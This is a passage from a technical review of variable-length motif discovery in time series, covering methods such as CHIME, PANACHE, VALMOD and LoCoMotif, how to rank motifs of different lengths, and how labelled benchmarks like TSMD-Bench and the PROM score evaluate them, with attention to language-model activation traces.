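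*Discovering Subdimensional Motifs of Different Lengths in Large-Scale Multivariate Time Series* (Gao and Lin, 2019) extends HIME to series with several dimensions. Its algorithm, CHIME, grows a match in one dimension and then checks whether the words at the same two places also match in the others, so it can find patterns that occur in only some of the dimensions. On 50 dimensions of a million points each, CHIME took 28 minutes, plus 31 minutes for the final distance check. This makes it attractive for activation vectors, but doubling the number of dimensions roughly tripled the running time in tests with up to 200, and a language model's activation vector can have thousands. CHIME also needs a match in at least one individual dimension to start from. A network may represent a quantity as a direction that involves many dimensions weakly, and CHIME would probably miss a motif along that direction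 unless the analyst first projected the activations onto it.

### Reading several lengths off one distance matrix

In *Variable Length Motif Discovery in Time Series Data* (2023), Van Onsem, Ledoux and colleagues reject SAX because similar windows often fall on different sides of a letter boundary. Their method computes true distances between windows of only one length, then assembles longer motifs from the results.

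The method starts with a table of distances between all windows of a fixed length, 20 points in the published examples, and marks every distance below a cutoff as a match. Each diagonal of the table compares the series with a copy of itself shifted by a fixed amount, so a long repeat appears as a run of matches along one diagonal. For example, two identical stretches of 50 points produce 31 consecutive matches between 20-point windows.

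The program processes the diagonals with the most matches first. From each match, it extends the motif as long as the matrix profile stays below the cutoff somewhere in the permitted range. It allows gaps, so a noisy section doesn't necessarily split a motif in two. It also limits the motif's length to the shift between its two occurrences, so they can't overlap.

This extension step is permissive, because a low value in the matrix profile shows only that a window has a close match somewhere, not that it matches the corresponding part of the other occurrence. The program therefore computes the distance between the two complete stretches before accepting them. If they are too far apart, it looks for shorter motifs inside them. Once it accepts a motif, it finds all other occurrences and removes them from the table. If a motif contains several repetitions of one cycle, the program cuts it down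 to a single cycle.

Van Onsem and colleagues use a distance that compares scale as well as shape. It includes a term for the ratio between the two windows' standard deviations, so a large spike no longer matches a tiny one. With their settings, two windows of equal scale match if their correlation is at least 0.84, and two windows of identical shape fail to match if one varies more than 2.13 times as much as the other. In a sparse feature's firing strengths, isolated spikes of different heights produce false motifs. This distance could reduce them, but it would also separate strong and weak runs of the same computation.

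The tests covered a synthetic series, counts of New York taxi passengers, and 25 series from customers of Skyline Communications, a network monitoring company that employs all but one of the paper's authors. In the taxi data, the program found a daily and a weekly pattern. In one of the telecom series, it found a motif of 288 points and another of 12. The 12-point motif was shorter than the window because its two occurrences started so close together that the shift limited their length. The program ran about three to eight times faster than a Python version of VALMOD searching lengths from 10 to 300.

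None of these series had motif labels, so Van Onsem and colleagues checked the output by eye. They had selected the telecom series because each contained a motif. The results show that one distance table can reveal motifs of very different lengths, but they don't show how many it misses.

The method's design suggests several likely gaps. A motif that is visible only in windows longer than the chosen one produces no matches to extend. The final step also discards motifs that are not unusually variable, by requiring their standard deviation to exceed the series' median by 1.5 times the interquartile range. A recurring computation in a network has no obvious reason to meet this condition. (Applied literally, the rule would seem to reject the daily taxi pattern too, since that pattern fills most of the series, so the program may apply it differently.)

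Memory limits the method to fairly short series. At one byte per entry, the table takes up 100 megabytes for 10,000 points and 250 gigabytes for 500,000. Van Onsem and colleagues suggest recomputing entries as needed, which they estimate would at most double the running time.

### One pass with PANACHE

PANACHE, which Ranade introduced in July 2026, returns an approximate pan-matrix profile. The user still gives a range of lengths, but the program reads the series once and compares only windows that a hash table groups together.

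To group windows by shape, PANACHE describes each one by its Fourier coefficients. Coefficient k measures how strongly the window follows a wave with k cycles. Coefficient 0 depends only on the mean, so subtracting the mean leaves the other coefficients unchanged. Dividing these other coefficients by the window's standard deviation gives the coefficients of the z-normalized window.

The program can update each coefficient as the window slides by subtracting the value that leaves, adding the one that enters, and multiplying the result by a fixed complex number, e^(2πik/ℓ). In the ten-token trace, coefficient 1 of the window at token 1 is −4. Moving the window to token 2 subtracts 1 and adds 2, which gives −3. For ℓ = 4 and k = 1 the multiplier is i, so the new coefficient is −3i, the same as computing it directly from (3, 5, 3, 2).

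PANACHE does this only at anchor lengths, which by default are every second length in the range plus the longest. It keeps at most the first 15 coefficients after coefficient 0 and converts them into a 24-bit signature. Each bit records which side of a random plane the window falls on, so windows of similar shape tend to agree on most bits. The first bits of the signature determine the window's bucket in the hash table. The program uses more of these bits as the series grows, which keeps the average bucket at no more than 16 windows. For each new window, it then considers at most 128 earlier windows from the same bucket and, on longer series, from a few neighbouring buckets.

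Most of these candidates don't need a full comparison. By Parseval's theorem, the squared distance between two z-normalized windows equals the sum of the squared differences between all their Fourier coefficients, divided by ℓ. Leaving out some coefficients can only make the sum smaller. If F(i, k) is coefficient k of window i after division by the standard deviation, this gives the lower bound

LB² = (2/ℓ) × Σ |F(i, k) − F(j, k)|², summed over the stored coefficients.

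(The factor 2 appears because each coefficient of a real series has a mirror image of the same size.)

For the windows at tokens 2 and 6 of the ten-token trace, coefficient 1 alone gives a lower bound of 3.55 on their distance, which is actually 3.56. If the program has already found their nearest neighbours, at distances of 2.35 and 1.62, it can skip this pair because the bound is larger than both. In an electrocardiogram example from Ranade, the bound eliminated 214 of 215 candidates.

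PANACHE computes the exact distance for each remaining pair from the original values. After reading the series, it makes two further searches. The first sorts the windows in overcrowded buckets by a random projection and compares each window with its neighbours in that order. The second computes exact distances around the best motifs found so far, for lengths up to six points shorter or longer and starts up to four points away. This covers many of the lengths between the anchors.

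### Exact distances, missing neighbours

Every distance that PANACHE reports is exact because it is computed from an actual pair. The hash table and the Fourier bound only determine which pairs PANACHE examines. A true profile value is the minimum over all permitted pairs, whereas PANACHE takes the minimum over some of them, so its value can be too high but never too low (apart from rounding). A low value therefore proves that a close match exists, but a close match may also exist where the value is high or missing.

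Ranade shows this by switching off parts of the program. On an electrocardiogram series of 93,398 points, a version that indexed every length but skipped the final searches reported a best distance of 0.0526. That distance was correct, but the version had missed eight closer matches, at distances between 0.0448 and 0.0483. One of its buckets held 9,994 windows, but it could inspect only 128. PANACHE found 609 of the 740 motifs in the full benchmark when it used anchors at every second length and no final searches. Of the 131 it missed, 127 were at skipped lengths.

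The hash table also favours nearly identical pairs. Two windows whose coefficients form an angle θ agree on each bit with probability 1 − θ/π. If the program keeps enough coefficients, the cosine of that angle is close to the windows' correlation. A series of 64,000 points uses 12 bits to choose a bucket, which gives these chances:

| Correlation | Same bucket at one anchor length | Same bucket at one or more of four |
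|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 28% | 73% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 49% |

The last column assumes that a motif persists over eight consecutive lengths, the median in Ranade's tests, and so meets four anchors. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the program has further chances to find the motif when both windows shift by a point or two, but it can also miss a pair whose windows land in the same crowded bucket. Still, PANACHE should find near-copies almost every time and mediocre matches much less reliably.

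### What PANACHE's benchmark covers

Ranade compared PANACHE with exact results on 17 configurations, made from ten public datasets of 1,600 to 64,000 points each. PANACHE recovered the top 20 motifs in every configuration, 340 in total. It reported 310 at the correct position, and the other 30 counted because its best distance at that length was close enough to the exact one.

These results are good, but they are a weaker test than 340 motifs would suggest. In six of the configurations, all top 20 motifs are exact duplicates with a distance of zero. Of the 220 motifs in the other eleven, PANACHE found 203 at the correct position. The same pattern can also fill several places in the top 20, because the ranking removes overlapping entries only when they have the same length. Ranade's list of the twenty rarest motifs includes eight entries from one series, which appear to be the two ends of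 a single pair at lengths 30, 31, 32 and 33.

The benchmark also concentrates on short, nearly perfect matches. Ranade ranks motifs by raw distance, which favours the shortest windows. No motif that occurs as a single isolated pair is longer than 35 points, although many of the searches extended to 80. PANACHE recovered all 123 of these pairs, so unlike HIME, it doesn't need many copies of a pattern. However, the matches listed for the twenty rarest motifs all have correlations above 0.999, where the hash table works best. The benchmark gives little evidence of how often PANACHE would find a 70-token motif with a correlation of 0.95.

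The largest test used five million points and all 51 lengths from 30 to 80. PANACHE finished in 6.0 minutes, including the final searches. SCAMP, the fastest exact method tested, took 7.95 hours on the same server and 38.3 minutes on an H100 graphics processor. Ranade made this series by repeating a recording of 152,000 points about 33 times, so every window has exact copies and the top 20 motifs all have a distance of zero. The run therefore tests speed and memory but not the ability to find difficult motifs.

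Two shorter series without such duplicates are more informative. On 630,000 points of electrocardiogram data and 660,000 points from the FordA dataset, PANACHE finished in 20 and 34 seconds, about 15 times faster than SCAMP on the same server. It found 21 of the 40 top motifs at the correct position, and the distances it found for the rest were similar to the correct ones. At around 8,000 points it had little or no speed advantage, because both programs finished in a fraction of a second.

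PANACHE also covers a narrower range of lengths than the other approximate methods. It searched lengths from 30 to 80, a ratio of only 2.7, compared with 10 for HIME's run on a million points. PANACHE's work and memory still grow with the number of lengths, because it keeps a separate hash table for each anchor. Its five-million-point run used 35.5 gigabytes. If memory grows in proportion to the number of points and lengths, searching 500,000 points at every length from 256 to 4,096, as Linardi and colleagues did with VALMOD, would need about 270 gigabytes.

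Ranade's tests all used an exclusion zone of eight points. Two windows counted as separate if they started at least that far apart, whatever their length, so two 80-point windows could share 72 of their values. This doesn't affect the recovery scores, because the exact reference used the same rule, but on a smooth activation trace the top of the list could fill with trivial matches. An analyst would need a wider exclusion zone for long windows.

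PANACHE is most likely to miss moderately close matches, patterns that stand out at only one or two lengths, and good pairs in crowded buckets. Crowding could be common in language model traces if the text repeats a fixed format many times, since this would produce thousands of similar windows. A rarer computation with a similar shape could then fall into the same bucket and not be compared.

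## How to rank motifs of different lengths

Searching many lengths produces a separate list of motifs for each length. Combining the lists into one ranking requires a score that compares a 10-token pair fairly with a 100-token pair. The methods described so far use different scores. For example, Ranade sorts PANACHE's motifs by raw distance, while VALMP divides each distance by √ℓ.

### Four scores

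The identity d² = 2ℓ(1 − ρ) shows how the usual scores depend on length. These three pairs of windows all have a correlation of 0.9:

| Window length ℓ | Raw distance d | d/ℓ | d/√ℓ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.224 | 0.447 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.79 | 0.112 | 0.447 | 0.9 |
| 64 | 3.58 | 0.056 | 0.447 | 0.9 |

Ranking by raw distance puts the shortest pair first, although all three pairs match equally well. It can even put a poor match above a good one. A 4-token pair with a correlation of 0.5 has a distance of 2.00, while a 64-token pair with a correlation of 0.95 has a distance of 2.53.

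Dividing by ℓ overcorrects. A 200-token pair with a correlation of 0.5 then gets the same score, 0.071, as a 4-token pair with a correlation of 0.99.

Dividing by length works for text strings because edit distance counts the changed letters, so the result is the share that changed. Linardi and colleagues compare "cat" and "cot", which differ in one letter out of three, with "concatenation" and "concameration", which differ in two out of thirteen. But Euclidean distance is the square root of a sum over tokens, so if the average mismatch per token stays the same, the distance grows in proportion to √ℓ rather than ℓ.

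Dividing by √ℓ leaves √(2(1 − ρ)), which doesn't contain ℓ and falls whenever the correlation rises. Ranking by d/√ℓ, lowest first, therefore gives exactly the same order as ranking by correlation, highest first. (*Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths* describes dividing by the square root of the reciprocal of the length. Taken literally, this would multiply the distance by √ℓ and make the bias worse, so it is probably a slip.)

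### The TRACE test

Linardi and colleagues motivate the √ℓ correction with the example of a washing machine, whose electrical signature stretches on a cold day because the water takes longer to heat. Two slow runs should get about the same score as two fast ones. To test the correction, they downsampled two series from the public TRACE dataset to a range of lengths and measured the distance between them at each length. The raw distance d was lowest for the shortest versions and d/ℓ was lowest for the longest, while d/√ℓ stayed almost constant.

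This shows that one shape sampled at different rates keeps its score. The identity predicts this, because downsampling a smooth curve barely changes its shape, and so barely affects the correlation. This is useful if a network runs through the same steps at different speeds. But the test uses only one pair of series, which represent two occurrences of the same pattern, and doesn't examine how closely unrelated windows match at each length.

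(Linardi and colleagues also write that the correction aims to favour longer motifs. At equal correlation, however, it produces a tie.)

### Short windows match by chance

Any two non-constant windows of 2 tokens have a correlation of exactly +1 or −1. A z-normalized window of 3 tokens is a point on a circle, and the correlation of two such windows is the cosine of the angle between them, so it exceeds 0.95 when the angle is below 18.2 degrees. If the values are independent Gaussian noise, every point on the circle is equally likely, and this happens for 18.2/180, or about 10 percent, of pairs.

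Longer windows are points on higher-dimensional spheres, where two random points are less likely to be close together. Each additional token reduces the chance of a correlation above 0.95 by a factor of roughly three to four. The next table shows this effect for a trace of 10,000 tokens of independent noise, which has about 50 million pairs of windows at each length listed. The last column gives the correlation that only one pair exceeds on average.

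| Window length | Chance that a pair exceeds 0.95 | Expected pairs above 0.95 | Correlation exceeded by one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 5 million | over 0.99999 |
| 5 | 0.67% | 330,000 | 0.99999 |
| 10 | 0.0013% | 640 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1 in 13 billion | 0.004 | 0.91 |
| 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.69 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.52 |

Ranking by correlation, or equivalently by d/√ℓ, therefore still favours short windows. In this trace, a 10-token chance match with a correlation of 0.99 would rank above a real 100-token repeat at 0.95, although noise would practically never produce a 100-token match with a correlation that high.

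The number of pairs also matters. A trace ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs, so the expected number of 10-token pairs with a correlation above 0.95 rises from 640 to 64,000. For 20-token pairs, the correlation that only one pair is expected to exceed rises from 0.91 to 0.94.

Autocorrelation makes chance matches more common, because neighbouring values in a smooth trace are similar and a window therefore contains less independent information than the same number of unrelated values. Suppose each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus new noise. By a standard approximation, correlations between 100-token windows then vary about as much as those between windows of 10 or 11 independent values. The approximation is unreliable for the extreme correlations that a motif search selects, but the best chance match at 100 tokens would clearly be well above 0.52. The figures in the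 table are therefore too optimistic for most real traces.

### Ranking by significance

Serrà, Serra and colleagues (2015) measured this effect on real data in *Ranking and significance of variable-length similarity-based time series motifs*. They use "normalized" to mean corrected for length. They first z-normalize all windows, then compare them using eight measures, including Euclidean distance divided by √ℓ, squared distance divided by ℓ, and Pearson correlation. Their criticism therefore applies directly to the scores used by VALMOD and SKIMP.

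One example uses 10,000 points of brain activity recorded during sleep. Among the ten closest pairs at each length, the score d/√ℓ (distance divided by the square root of length) rises steadily between lengths 5 and 100, and it is more than four times as high between lengths 400 and 500. An analyst might have to choose between a motif of length 30 with a score of 0.202 and one of length 40 with a score of 0.219, which correspond to correlations of 0.980 and 0.976. The shorter motif has the better (lower) score, but the longer one could still be less likely to have arisen by chance.

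Serrà and colleagues drew 2,000 random pairs of non-overlapping segments at every length from 5 to 500 in nine datasets, and compared the score distributions at different lengths. They found that the lowest quarters of the distributions generally differed significantly when the lengths were more than 40 points apart, and concluded that comparing motifs whose lengths differ that much is "hardly justifiable".

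The figure of 40 depends on the number of sampled pairs, so it isn't a general limit. With more pairs, the same test would have detected differences between closer lengths. It also summarizes the whole range up to 500, so it mostly reflects comparisons such as 200 with 240, whereas chance matches change much more between 5 and 45. The eight measures also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because Euclidean distance, squared distance, correlation and cosine dissimilarity all rank pairs of z-normalized windows of the same length identically.

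The exception was an artificial random walk, on which several of the measures gave similar distributions even for lengths 100 points apart. This is probably because a random walk looks statistically the same at every scale, so long windows resemble stretched short ones. The size of the length bias therefore depends on the data, and no fixed function of ℓ can remove it from every trace.

Serrà and colleagues propose to estimate the bias from the series itself:

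1. For each length, draw 2,000 random non-overlapping pairs and compute their length-normalized distances.
2. Fit a beta distribution to these distances. It has two shape parameters, α and β, and a maximum distance m.
3. Smooth each of the three parameters across lengths by fitting a ratio of two polynomials. The whole model then needs only 6 to 21 coefficients.
4. Replace each motif's distance with the share of random pairs that the fitted distribution places at or below that distance.
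5. Rank the motifs of all lengths by this share, lowest first.

For windows of length 460 in an insect recording, the reported parameters are α = 9.37, β = 3.03 and m = 1.93. A pair with a correlation of 0.9 has a normalized distance of 0.447, and under this distribution about 1 in 23,000 random pairs are at least that close. The parameter α indicates how strong the autocorrelation is. For independent noise, the corresponding exponent is ℓ − 2, or 458 here. The fitted value of 9.37 suggests that, for close matches, these windows behave as if they had only about 11 independent values.

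Serrà and colleagues tested how well the model fits, but they used no labelled motifs and did not test whether it ranks real motifs above false ones. The average gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions was small, with a median of 0.006. The fit was weaker in the lowest quarter of the distribution, where their test gave a median p-value of 0.10, compared with about 0.5 for a correct model.

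The model also has to extrapolate far beyond its data. It is fitted to the 500 pairs in the lowest quarter of each sample, while the best motif in a 10,000-token trace is the closest of about 50 million pairs. A small error in α would therefore change the motif's estimated probability by a large factor. That probability also has to be multiplied by the number of pairs before it can serve as a significance level. If one pair in a million is as close as a given motif, a trace with 50 million pairs should contain about 50 of them.

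Another weakness is that the random pairs come from the same series as the motifs. If a pattern fills much of the series, many random pairs are repeats of it, so the pattern scores as unremarkable.

*Finding and Visualizing Time Series Motifs of All Lengths* says that ranking motifs of different lengths is "a non-issue" for anyone who works with correlations. A correlation of 0.9 does describe the same closeness of fit at any length, but it is weaker evidence of a real motif when the match is short, because it is common by chance at 5 tokens and very rare at 100 tokens of independent noise.

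The difference probably mattered little in SKIMP's DNA examples. The repeats in them were nearly exact, and researchers usually convert DNA to a series by adding a step up or down for each base, which produces something like a random walk. If Madrid and colleagues did the same, their data resembled the kind on which Serrà and colleagues found the scores comparable.

### Baselines from scrambled data

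Another way to estimate how many matches occur by chance is to search data that contain no real motifs. *Time Series Motifs Statistical Significance* (Castro and Azevedo, 2011) describes a randomly generated dataset of length 65,536 in which a search found 65 motifs, one of them with four occurrences. The paper therefore converts windows into words and estimates how often each word should occur by chance, using a Markov chain that predicts each letter from the preceding ones. Comparing this expected count with the observed count gives each word's p-value. The ranking is based on frequency, so it suits patterns with many occurrences better than a single, very close pair.

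For motif pairs, an analyst can scramble the trace many times and run the same search on every copy. A motif's p-value is the share of copies whose best match at that length is at least as good as the motif. Counting the original trace among the copies keeps this value above zero. This method accounts for window length and the number of pairs compared, and it doesn't require fitting a distribution.

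The result depends on how the analyst shuffles the data. *Motifs in temporal hypergraphs* (2026), which studies recurring patterns of group interaction, warns that shuffling all the timestamps spreads related events too far apart and makes motifs artificially rare in the shuffled data. It recommends shuffling within time windows about as long as the motif.

A full shuffle causes a similar problem in an activation trace because it removes the autocorrelation. Chance matches become as rare as in independent noise, so ordinary smooth windows look significant. Shuffling within short windows would preserve slow drift but still destroy the smoothness from one token to the next. Cutting the trace into blocks and shuffling the blocks would probably be better, because this breaks up repeats longer than a block but keeps the smoothness inside each one. Randomizing the phases of the trace's Fourier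 components preserves the autocorrelation more completely but would turn the isolated spikes of a sparse feature into something closer to Gaussian noise.

P-values from scrambled copies also have limited resolution. With 1,000 copies, every motif that scores higher in the real data than in all the copies gets the same p-value, so the strongest motifs are tied. A z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a motif's score lies above its average in the copies, can separate them, but converting it into a probability requires assuming a shape for the distribution. *Higher-Order Functional Networks from Event Time Series* (2025) compared p-values and z-scores on artificial symbol sequences with planted motifs of lengths 2, 3 and 4. Which worked better depended on the amount of data, the motif length and the number of different symbols.

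A related problem is how to rank a long motif that contains a shorter one. *MASA* (2018) offers a solution for series converted into sequences of states. After accepting a short motif, it treats that motif as a single state when testing longer ones. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 states contains a, b and c with a frequency of 10 percent each, and "ab" is an accepted motif with a frequency of 5 percent. If all states were independent, "abc" should occur about once, so five occurrences would be surprising (p ≈ 0.004). But given the frequency of "ab", the expected number is five, so "abc" adds nothing to "ab". A similar test for real-valued traces would check whether the additional tokens of a longer motif match better than chance.

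### Noise in flat windows

Chance matches favour short windows, but noise can favour long ones, because z-normalization magnifies the noise in a nearly flat window. De Paepe, Janssens and Van Hoecke demonstrate this magnification in *Eliminating Noise in the Matrix Profile* (2019) with three pairs of straight lines. The slope differs from pair to pair, but the noise is identical. The distance between the two lines is 7.61 in the flattest pair, 3.55 in the next and 1.81 in the steepest.

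They also calculate how much distance noise adds. If two windows contain the same signal with variance σ_S², and each has independent noise with variance σ_N², the expected squared distance is

E[d²] = (2ℓ + 2) × σ_N² / (σ_S² + σ_N²).

Dividing by ℓ removes most of the direct dependence on length. But short windows often contain less of the signal's rise and fall, so noise makes up a larger share of their variance, as in the noisy sine wave discussed earlier.

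(The factor should apparently be 2ℓ − 2. The noise in a window's mean comes from the noise in its values, but the derivation treats the two as independent. The difference is negligible at 150 points but large at 5, where the formula subtracts 50 percent too much.)

De Paepe and colleagues subtract this expected amount from the squared distance, using the larger of the two windows' variances in the denominator. In a test on 17 series of computer workload data, the correction raised the number of anomalies found from 24 to 28 out of 30 and lowered the number of wrong guesses from 80 to 56. It also improved average results when locating changes between lying, sitting and standing. They didn't test it on motif discovery. predict-idlab's *distancematrix.valmod*, an implementation of VALMOD, has a noise-level setting that lets motif searches use the correction, but the default is zero.

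De Paepe and colleagues note that the correction can make many flat windows exact matches for one another. This does little harm when looking for anomalies, which have high distances, but in a motif search these windows would fill the top of the ranking.

An analyst can demote unwanted motifs with an annotation vector, which gives each window a weight *a* between 0 (unwanted) and 1 (wanted). STUMPY's *Guided Motif Search With Annotation Vectors* adds (1 − *a*) times the largest value in the matrix profile to each window's distance. When combining several lengths, it makes sense to first divide the distances by √ℓ, where ℓ is the window length, and then use the same maximum for all lengths.

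The correction also requires an estimate of the noise. De Paepe and colleagues estimate it as the 5th percentile of the windows' standard deviations, which assumes that the flattest windows contain only noise. Activations have no measurement noise in the usual sense, since the network computes them directly. Small differences between two runs of the same computation could come from the surrounding text and may be meaningful. De Paepe and colleagues leave noise from the process itself to future work.

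### Should windows be z-normalized at all?

All the scores so far compare z-normalized windows. *Discovering Leitmotifs in Multidimensional Time Series* (2024) uses z-normalized distance "like all prior work", although its program also offers alternatives. The usual reason, given for example in *QSMP* (2026), is that normalization reduces the effects of slow drift and changes in amplitude. For example, two heartbeats can still match if a sensor slips and the signal weakens. Castro and Azevedo call comparisons without normalization meaningless.

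Höppner (2014) argues in *Less is More* against using z-normalization carelessly. His objection is especially relevant to neural networks because z-normalizing a feature's projection discards how strongly the feature is present. A window that rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and back becomes identical to one that rises from 10 to 30 and back, although the feature may be practically absent in the first and dominant in the second.

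An unnormalized matrix profile is possible too. *Efficient Matrix Profile Computation Using Different Distance Functions* (2019) covers plain Euclidean distance and a more general family of distances. For ranking across lengths, the natural unnormalized score is the mean squared difference per token:

MSD = (1/ℓ) × Σ (xₖ − yₖ)², summed over k = 1, …, ℓ.

Because it is an average, it doesn't grow just because the windows get longer. It also splits into three parts:

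MSD = (μₓ − μᵧ)² + (σₓ − σᵧ)² + 2σₓσᵧ(1 − ρ).

The first part measures the difference in level, the second the difference in spread and the third the difference in shape. For z-normalized windows, only the third part remains, and it equals 2(1 − ρ), or d²/ℓ. The unnormalized score therefore extends the usual one.

In the ten-token trace from the first section, the motif pair (1, 3, 5, 3) and (4, 8, 10, 6) has an MSD of 17. The difference in level contributes 16 of this, the difference in spread 0.68 and the difference in shape only 0.32. The pair with the lowest MSD in the trace is (1, 3, 5, 3) and (3, 2, 2, 4), at 3.75. These windows have similar levels, but their correlation is −0.43. An unnormalized search can thus return two windows that share only a similar level of activity.

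Unnormalized distance also favours stretches with little activity. Two runs of zeros have an MSD of 0, so the best motifs in a sparse feature's firing strengths would be stretches where the feature did not fire. A z-normalized search excludes such constant windows, but an unnormalized search needs a separate rule to exclude them, such as a minimum standard deviation or average strength.

The MSD is in squared units of the trace, so scores from different features or layers aren't directly comparable. Dividing by the variance of the whole trace makes them more comparable, and two unrelated windows then score about 2 on average. Short windows are still more likely than long ones to match by chance. In independent Gaussian noise, about 25 percent of single-token pairs score below 0.2, compared with 0.02 percent of 10-token pairs. A ranking by MSD therefore also needs a baseline for each length.

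The three-part formula also allows a compromise. An analyst can search with z-normalized distance, assess each motif against the baseline for its length, and report the differences in level and spread separately. If strength matters, the analyst can then limit these two differences to remove pairs that have similar shapes but different strengths. Applying the limit only after the search can miss pairs of similar strength, because the search may return a much weaker window as the nearest neighbour in shape and leave out a slightly less similar window at the right strength. To find such pairs, the analyst has to apply the limit during the search or use an unnormalized distance from the start.

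## Which methods recover labelled motifs

A fast search can still return the wrong motifs. Testing accuracy requires series in which the repeated patterns are already labelled, and a score that compares those labels with a method's output. Experts have labelled individual motifs in few recordings, so in most papers researchers judge the results by eye. Since 2023, several studies have compared many methods on labelled data, but their results differ on which is best.

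### Series with known motifs

An older way to get labels is to insert short recordings of known types into a random walk. Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Motif Sets in Time Series*, show that this makes the task too easy. They inserted two to eight recordings into each of 20 random walks, then used a standard statistical test to identify the random-walk stretches and reported everything else as motifs. This method scored 0.98 out of 1 without comparing any windows with each other.

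TSMD-Bench builds its time series by joining instances from classification datasets, which are collections of short labelled recordings such as heartbeats, handwritten characters and spoken digits. It uses no random walks. The instances of any class that occurs more than once in a series form a true motif set. Joining instances at random could create extra motifs. In the sequence ABCFABDE, for example, where each letter stands for a class, the pair AB repeats as well as A and B. The benchmark therefore puts an instance of a class that occurs only once between any two motif occurrences, as in ACAFBDAEB, where A occurs three times and B twice.

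TSMD-Bench has 14 datasets, each with 50 series for tuning and 200 for testing. In 11 of them, every motif has the same length, between 8 and 1,197 points depending on the dataset. In the other three, occurrences of the same motif vary in length. Handwritten characters, for example, range from 60 to 182 points in length.

The construction makes the task easier than most real searches. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues kept only datasets whose classes a clustering algorithm could separate reasonably well without labels. Motifs also fill about half of each series, because *m* occurrences are separated by only *m* − 1 instances. The joins may produce sudden jumps that mark where a motif starts and ends. The datasets also don't systematically combine short motifs with long ones, the case VALMOD and the pan-matrix profile were designed for.

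The labels are too strict when two classes begin with the same shape. That shape is a real repeat, but a method loses points for reporting it.

### Scoring a search at half the right length

Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues score results with PROM (Precision-Recall under Optimal Matching). PROM first checks which found windows match true occurrences. The two match if the points they share make up more than half of all the points they cover together.

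PROM then pairs each found motif set with at most one true set, choosing the pairs that contain the most matches in total. Matches inside these pairs are true positives (TP). The remaining found windows are false positives (FP), and the remaining true occurrences are false negatives (FN). The scores are

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN),

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

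If a method returns more sets than the labels contain, the user can choose to ignore the extra ones.

Suppose a trace contains four occurrences of a 40-token motif A and three occurrences of a 20-token motif B. A search with 20-token windows returns two sets. The first has one window inside each occurrence of A, in the right place but at half the right length. The second has all three occurrences of B and one false match. Each window in the first set shares 20 tokens with an occurrence that covers 40, so its overlap rate is exactly 0.5 and it doesn't match. This leaves 3 true positives, 5 false positives and 4 false negatives. Longer windows for A change the scores as follows:

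| Window length for A | Overlap rate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 21 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

One extra token raises F1 from 0.40 to 0.93, and the next 19 tokens do not raise it further. PROM is therefore only a rough test of length. A window that lies inside the true occurrence, or encloses it, matches if its length is between half and double the true length. A window of the right length matches if it is shifted by less than a third of its length.

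The half-length windows score differently under other metrics. Guerrini and colleagues divide the overlap by the found length for precision and by the true length for recall, and count a match only when the ratio exceeds 50 percent. The windows for A then have perfect precision but zero recall. *Finding Motif Sets in Time Series* (2014), which introduced the SetFinder method, compares only starting points, so the half-length windows would count as perfect if they began at the right tokens.

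PROM's tolerance also means that a variable-length dataset doesn't necessarily require a variable-length method. The handwritten characters in the benchmark are 60 to 182 points long. A window of 105 points is more than half the longest length and less than double the shortest, so it could match every character.

### LoCoMotif

*LoCoMotif* (Van Wesenbeeck, Yurtman and colleagues, 2023) finds motifs whose occurrences can differ in length. It normalizes the whole series, then compares individual points instead of windows, giving every pair of points x and y the similarity exp(−‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical points and close to 0 for distant ones. Two similar stretches form a path of high values through the table of similarities. The path can advance by one point in both stretches, or by one point in one and two in the other, so one occurrence can be up to twice as long as the other. LoCoMotif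 tries every stretch within a user-given range of lengths as a template and collects the stretches that the paths connect to it. It selects the set with the best balance of similarity and share of the series covered, then repeats the search on what is left. The setting ρ controls how strictly points have to match. The method also accepts a vector at each position, and the user can turn off the stretching (time warping).

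The clearest evidence that warping helps comes from 40 recordings of physiotherapy exercises, in which patients move at varying speeds. LoCoMotif reached an average F1 of 0.88 with warping and 0.75 without it. However, Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues also gave the program the periods when patients were at rest, and they report each version's score at the ρ that performed best on those same recordings.

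### Results on joined series

The 2023 paper compares LoCoMotif with Motiflets, which selects one length within the range, and with VALMOD, which can give each motif set its own length. Its series have almost the same design as those in TSMD-Bench. For each comparison, the table gives the share of series on which LoCoMotif had the higher F1.

| Motif lengths in the data | Lengths searched | Series | Wins against Motiflets | Wins against VALMOD |
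|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The true length | 2,200 | 82% | 85% |
| Fixed | True length ± 25% | 2,200 | 78% | 86% |
| Fixed | True length ± 50% | 2,200 | 68% | 85% |
| Variable | 10th to 90th percentile | 600 | 87% | 85% |

With the true length, LoCoMotif also beat SetFinder on 67 percent of the fixed-length series.

LoCoMotif's lead in these results may not come from handling variable lengths. All three variable-length datasets have several dimensions, as do six of the eleven fixed-length ones. LoCoMotif used all the dimensions, while its competitors could use only one. On one variable-length dataset, recordings of Japanese vowels, tuning switched warping off, so LoCoMotif gave all occurrences in a set the same length. It still had the highest average score.

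In the 2024 study, Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues ran 11 methods on all of TSMD-Bench and ranked them by average F1 on each dataset. LoCoMotif's average rank was close to 1. The next best methods, at about 3.5, were Motiflets, the Re-Pair version of GrammarViz, and MMotifs, a STUMPY function that builds motif sets from a matrix profile of one length. LoCoMotif's advantage came more from higher precision than from higher recall.

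VALMOD and the method of Van Onsem and colleagues ranked near the bottom. Van Wesenbeeck and colleagues suggest that this may be because the benchmark lacks the differences in motif length that both methods are designed to handle. However, on the 11 fixed-length datasets, VALMOD received the true length as both its minimum and its maximum, so it did not have to search over lengths. Its low rank on those datasets must have other causes, such as its use of only one dimension or the way it expands a motif pair into a set.

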